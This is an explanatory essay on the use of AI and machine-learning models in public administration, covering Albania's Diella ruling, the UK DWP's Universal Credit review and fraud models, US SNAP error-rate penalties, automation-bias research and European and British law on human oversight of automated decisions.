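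The court published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as a data-processing tool with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The court said that responsibility stays with whichever body or official holds the power by law, and that they cannot use technology as an excuse to avoid it. It also called for human oversight and a way to suspend a compromised system. This reasoning resembles the NEH ruling, but the Albanian judges had no actual award to apply it to. A company that lost a tender would still need to know which official to complain about, and the government never named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

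### Choosing which benefit claims to check

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model at an earlier and less visible step, where it helps choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age on low incomes, staff will review. The model is conventional machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases and uses them to assess new ones. It allocates scrutiny, which few claimants want, but doesn't set anybody's payment. The department says a member of staff will always decide the outcome of a review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

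Britain's Targeted Case Review programme checks benefit claims to reduce incorrect payments. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog, puts overpayments at £9.5 billion in 2024–25. The overpayment rate for Universal Credit was 9.7 per cent, down from 12.4 per cent a year earlier. The programme began in 2022 and reviewed about 25,000 claims in its first year. The Department for Work and Pensions later reported that the programme had completed more than a million reviews and had nearly 6,000 staff. The department now claims savings of £1.7 billion.

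Most of the people reviewed were being paid correctly. The National Audit Office found that 20 per cent of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, fewer than the department had expected. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that criticises the trial, puts the figure at 21 per cent and argues that the reviews caused many people needless stress.

These figures are also the best argument for trying a model. If better selection raised the share of reviewed claims that are incorrect from 20 to 30 per cent, 1,000 reviews would find 300 errors instead of 200, and 100 fewer people would face a pointless review. The department could test this by mixing claims chosen by the model with claims chosen by its existing method. It could avoid telling reviewers which were which, because they might look harder for errors if they knew a model had flagged a claim.

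The main criticism concerns who gets picked. The department has used another machine-learning model since 2021 to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments that claimants later repay. Its own analysis from February 2024 found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, as Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported. That tool was still in use in April 2026, according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

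A disparity doesn't prove discrimination, because error rates may differ between groups. But UKAuthority reports that the department trained the advances model on past claims and fraud referrals, and past referrals can skew a model's predictions. Suppose two groups of 10,000 claimants each include 1,000 incorrect claims. Staff have checked 2,000 people in the first group and 500 in the second, and found 200 and 50 incorrect claims. A model trained to treat every unchecked claim as correct will rate the first group as four times as risky, even though both groups have the same error rate. Checking some claims at random would reveal the mistake.

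The department says that some of the new model's criteria must stay secret because people could otherwise evade them. That is reasonable, but the department could publish how often the model selects each group, and how often those selections are right, without revealing the criteria. In October 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked for figures of this kind. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It included no figures by group. The reply can be accurate even if a model influences who is investigated, because a caseworker reviews the advances model's flags first, so the model does not refer claims "directly".

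A search for overpayments also misses people who are paid too little. Officials' own mistakes caused £1.2 billion of underpayments in 2024–25, according to a parliamentary report summarised in Wired-Gov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. People missed out on about £3.7 billion more because they hadn't reported a change in their circumstances, such as a worsening disability. A model that looked for these cases would give claimants a reason to welcome a review.

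The department already has one model that people might want to be flagged by. It identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that this keeps 715 more cases a month out of arrears and saves the time of 49 full-time staff, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*. A false alarm presumably leads to little more than an unnecessary call to a family.

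### Food-stamp errors in the United States

Marketplace reports that American states are spending millions of dollars on "untested AI systems" for a still narrower task, scanning food stamp applications for possible mistakes before any money goes out. Food stamps, officially the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), help people on low incomes buy groceries. The federal government has traditionally paid for the benefits, while states decide who qualifies. The AI systems could be language models that read payslips and letters, conventional models that score applications, or both.

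The states' motive is financial. Under a budget law as Congress passed it in July 2025, states must pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027 if their payment error rate is 6 per cent or more. Their share is 5 per cent for an error rate of at least 6 but below 8 per cent, 10 per cent for a rate of at least 8 but below 10, and 15 per cent for a rate of 10 or more. The US Department of Agriculture put the national error rate at 10.93 per cent for the 2024 financial year. Most of this was overpayment, but the rate also includes underpayments, and it covers honest mistakes by applicants and officials as well as fraud.

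Because this scale moves in steps, a small drop in the error rate can save a state a lot of money. A state that hands out $1 billion a year would owe $100 million at an error rate of 8.1 per cent and $50 million at 7.9 per cent. A tool that costs a few million dollars could pay for itself many times over by preventing errors in $2 of every $1,000 handed out, so states have a reason to buy one before anyone has tested it.

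Catching a mistake before payment is also kinder to a household than catching it after the money is spent and has to be paid back. But a false alarm can delay help to a family that has run out of food, or lead to a wrongful refusal, which federal auditors count separately from the payment error rate. A state could therefore lower its error rate, and its bill, by using a tool that led staff to turn away eligible people whose files looked complicated. Anyone testing these systems should count wrongful refusals and delays as well as the payment errors prevented.

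### Do reviewers catch a system's mistakes?

Governments commonly respond to such worries by promising that a person will decide. Indian officials promised this for the rural employment programme that began in July 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G*, AI will suggest where to build small dams, compare images of worksites and flag possible fraud, while village assemblies and officials make the decisions. The digital rights lawyer Apar Gupta replies that algorithms will still influence who gets work and whose complaint officials believe. He cites research that found workers lost wages under an earlier attendance app because of poor connections and incorrect digital records.

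This arrangement, known as a human in the loop, protects people only if the human notices when the system is wrong. **Automation bias** is the tendency to rely on a system's output without checking it. It produces two kinds of error. A benefits officer might approve an incorrect claim because the system didn't flag it, or reject a correct one because the system did.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how people used a computer aid in a simulated flight task. All the participants had reliable instruments, and some also had the aid, which was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the people who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for people with instruments alone. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, people followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the instruments contradicted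 it.

In a more recent experiment on hiring, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates using simulated language-model recommendations. Without advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, their choices shifted towards that race. Participants followed severely biased recommendations about 90 per cent of the time, so having a person make the final choice did little to protect candidates from that bias.

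Reviewers can do much better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused a conventional risk model to show staff some wrong scores. Staff didn't know about the fault but were less likely to follow the model when its score was wrong than when it was right. They had spoken to the callers and could look up the families' records, so they had their own grounds for doubting a score. The participants in the hiring experiment had much less information.

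Automation bias may partly be a tendency to trust advice of any kind. In three experiments in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert, and found no evidence that people followed the algorithm more. The 1,345 participants in the last experiment were civil servants. They may have been unusually wary because the experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

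The Dutch childcare benefits scandal predates the use of language models in government. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, often demanded repayment of a whole year's support over a small mistake, and drove many into debt. From 2013, it used a self-learning risk model to select applications for manual checks, with Dutch or foreign nationality as one of the factors. The officials who did the checks received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Harsh rules and officials' own prejudices caused much of the harm, so a better model alone would not have prevented the scandal.

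There are so many British reviews that even careful staff could do a lot of harm. If 800,000 of a million reviewed claims were correct, and reviewers wrongly cut payments on 5 per cent of those, they would make 40,000 wrongful cuts. The department could measure its actual error rate with a method from airport security, where software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners spot them. Managers could falsely flag claims they knew to be correct, add them to the review queue and count how many were wrongly cut. The test should include contractors, because outside companies were to supply and train over 40 per cent of the reviewers, according to CPAG's *DWP’s Targeted Case Review*.

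### Can an oversight rule do harm?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, argues that requiring human oversight of algorithms can do more harm than good. He surveyed 41 such policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, so the policies give legitimacy to flawed tools. An agency can answer any doubt about a system's accuracy by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that official takes the blame instead of the managers who bought the system or the company that sold it.

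Green would require an agency to justify using any algorithm for a decision, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before it adopted a tool. The public could then review and reject the plan. By this standard, American states should not be using untested software on food-stamp applications, even if an official signs the final decision.

The Pennsylvania study is one reply to Green because it shows that oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz and colleagues (2024) try to define those conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system and the case, control over their own attention and conduct, and the right intentions. An official with four minutes per file and a target to meet lacks at least one of these conditions. But an agency can change targets and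 workloads, so this is a reason to redesign the job rather than give up on oversight.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) reply in *Humans in the Loop* that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person may also be there to explain a decision, treat an applicant with respect, or slow down a process that would otherwise move too fast. They want lawmakers to specify which of these jobs the person has. Their argument answers part of Green's criticism, because an official who can't detect a biased score may still be able to listen to a claimant and grant more time, but it leaves unanswered the charge that agencies use such officials to make a bad tool look acceptable.

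Green's objection applies especially to the British trial, because staff review claims only after the model has selected them. A reviewer can clear a claimant who should never have been selected, but only after the claimant has been through the review. Nobody reviews the incorrect claims that the model did not select. Judging whether the selection is fair requires figures on all the claims, which no individual reviewer has.

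### What European and British law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems according to their use, so its rules are the same for a language model and a conventional system. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether people qualify for essential public benefits, and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming those benefits. It also includes assessing people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Public tenders are not on the list, so if Albania joined the EU, that would not by itself make a system that scored companies' bids high-risk.

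Under the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The design must help overseers stay aware of automation bias and let them disregard or reverse an output. Public bodies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must first assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in benefits and credit, which leaves claimants without these protections for another 16 months.

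Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, each with safeguards. An agency can't avoid the rule just by calling its system an adviser. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

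Britain has loosened its version of this rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose changes took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health information used to assess disability benefits. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it, so an official who approves every recommendation without reading the file would not count.

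How this applies to choosing claims for review is less clear. DWP could argue that selecting a claim changes nobody's payment, and that the only significant decision comes later, from a member of staff. A claimant who lost money after missing a deadline for documents could answer that the review would not have started without the model.
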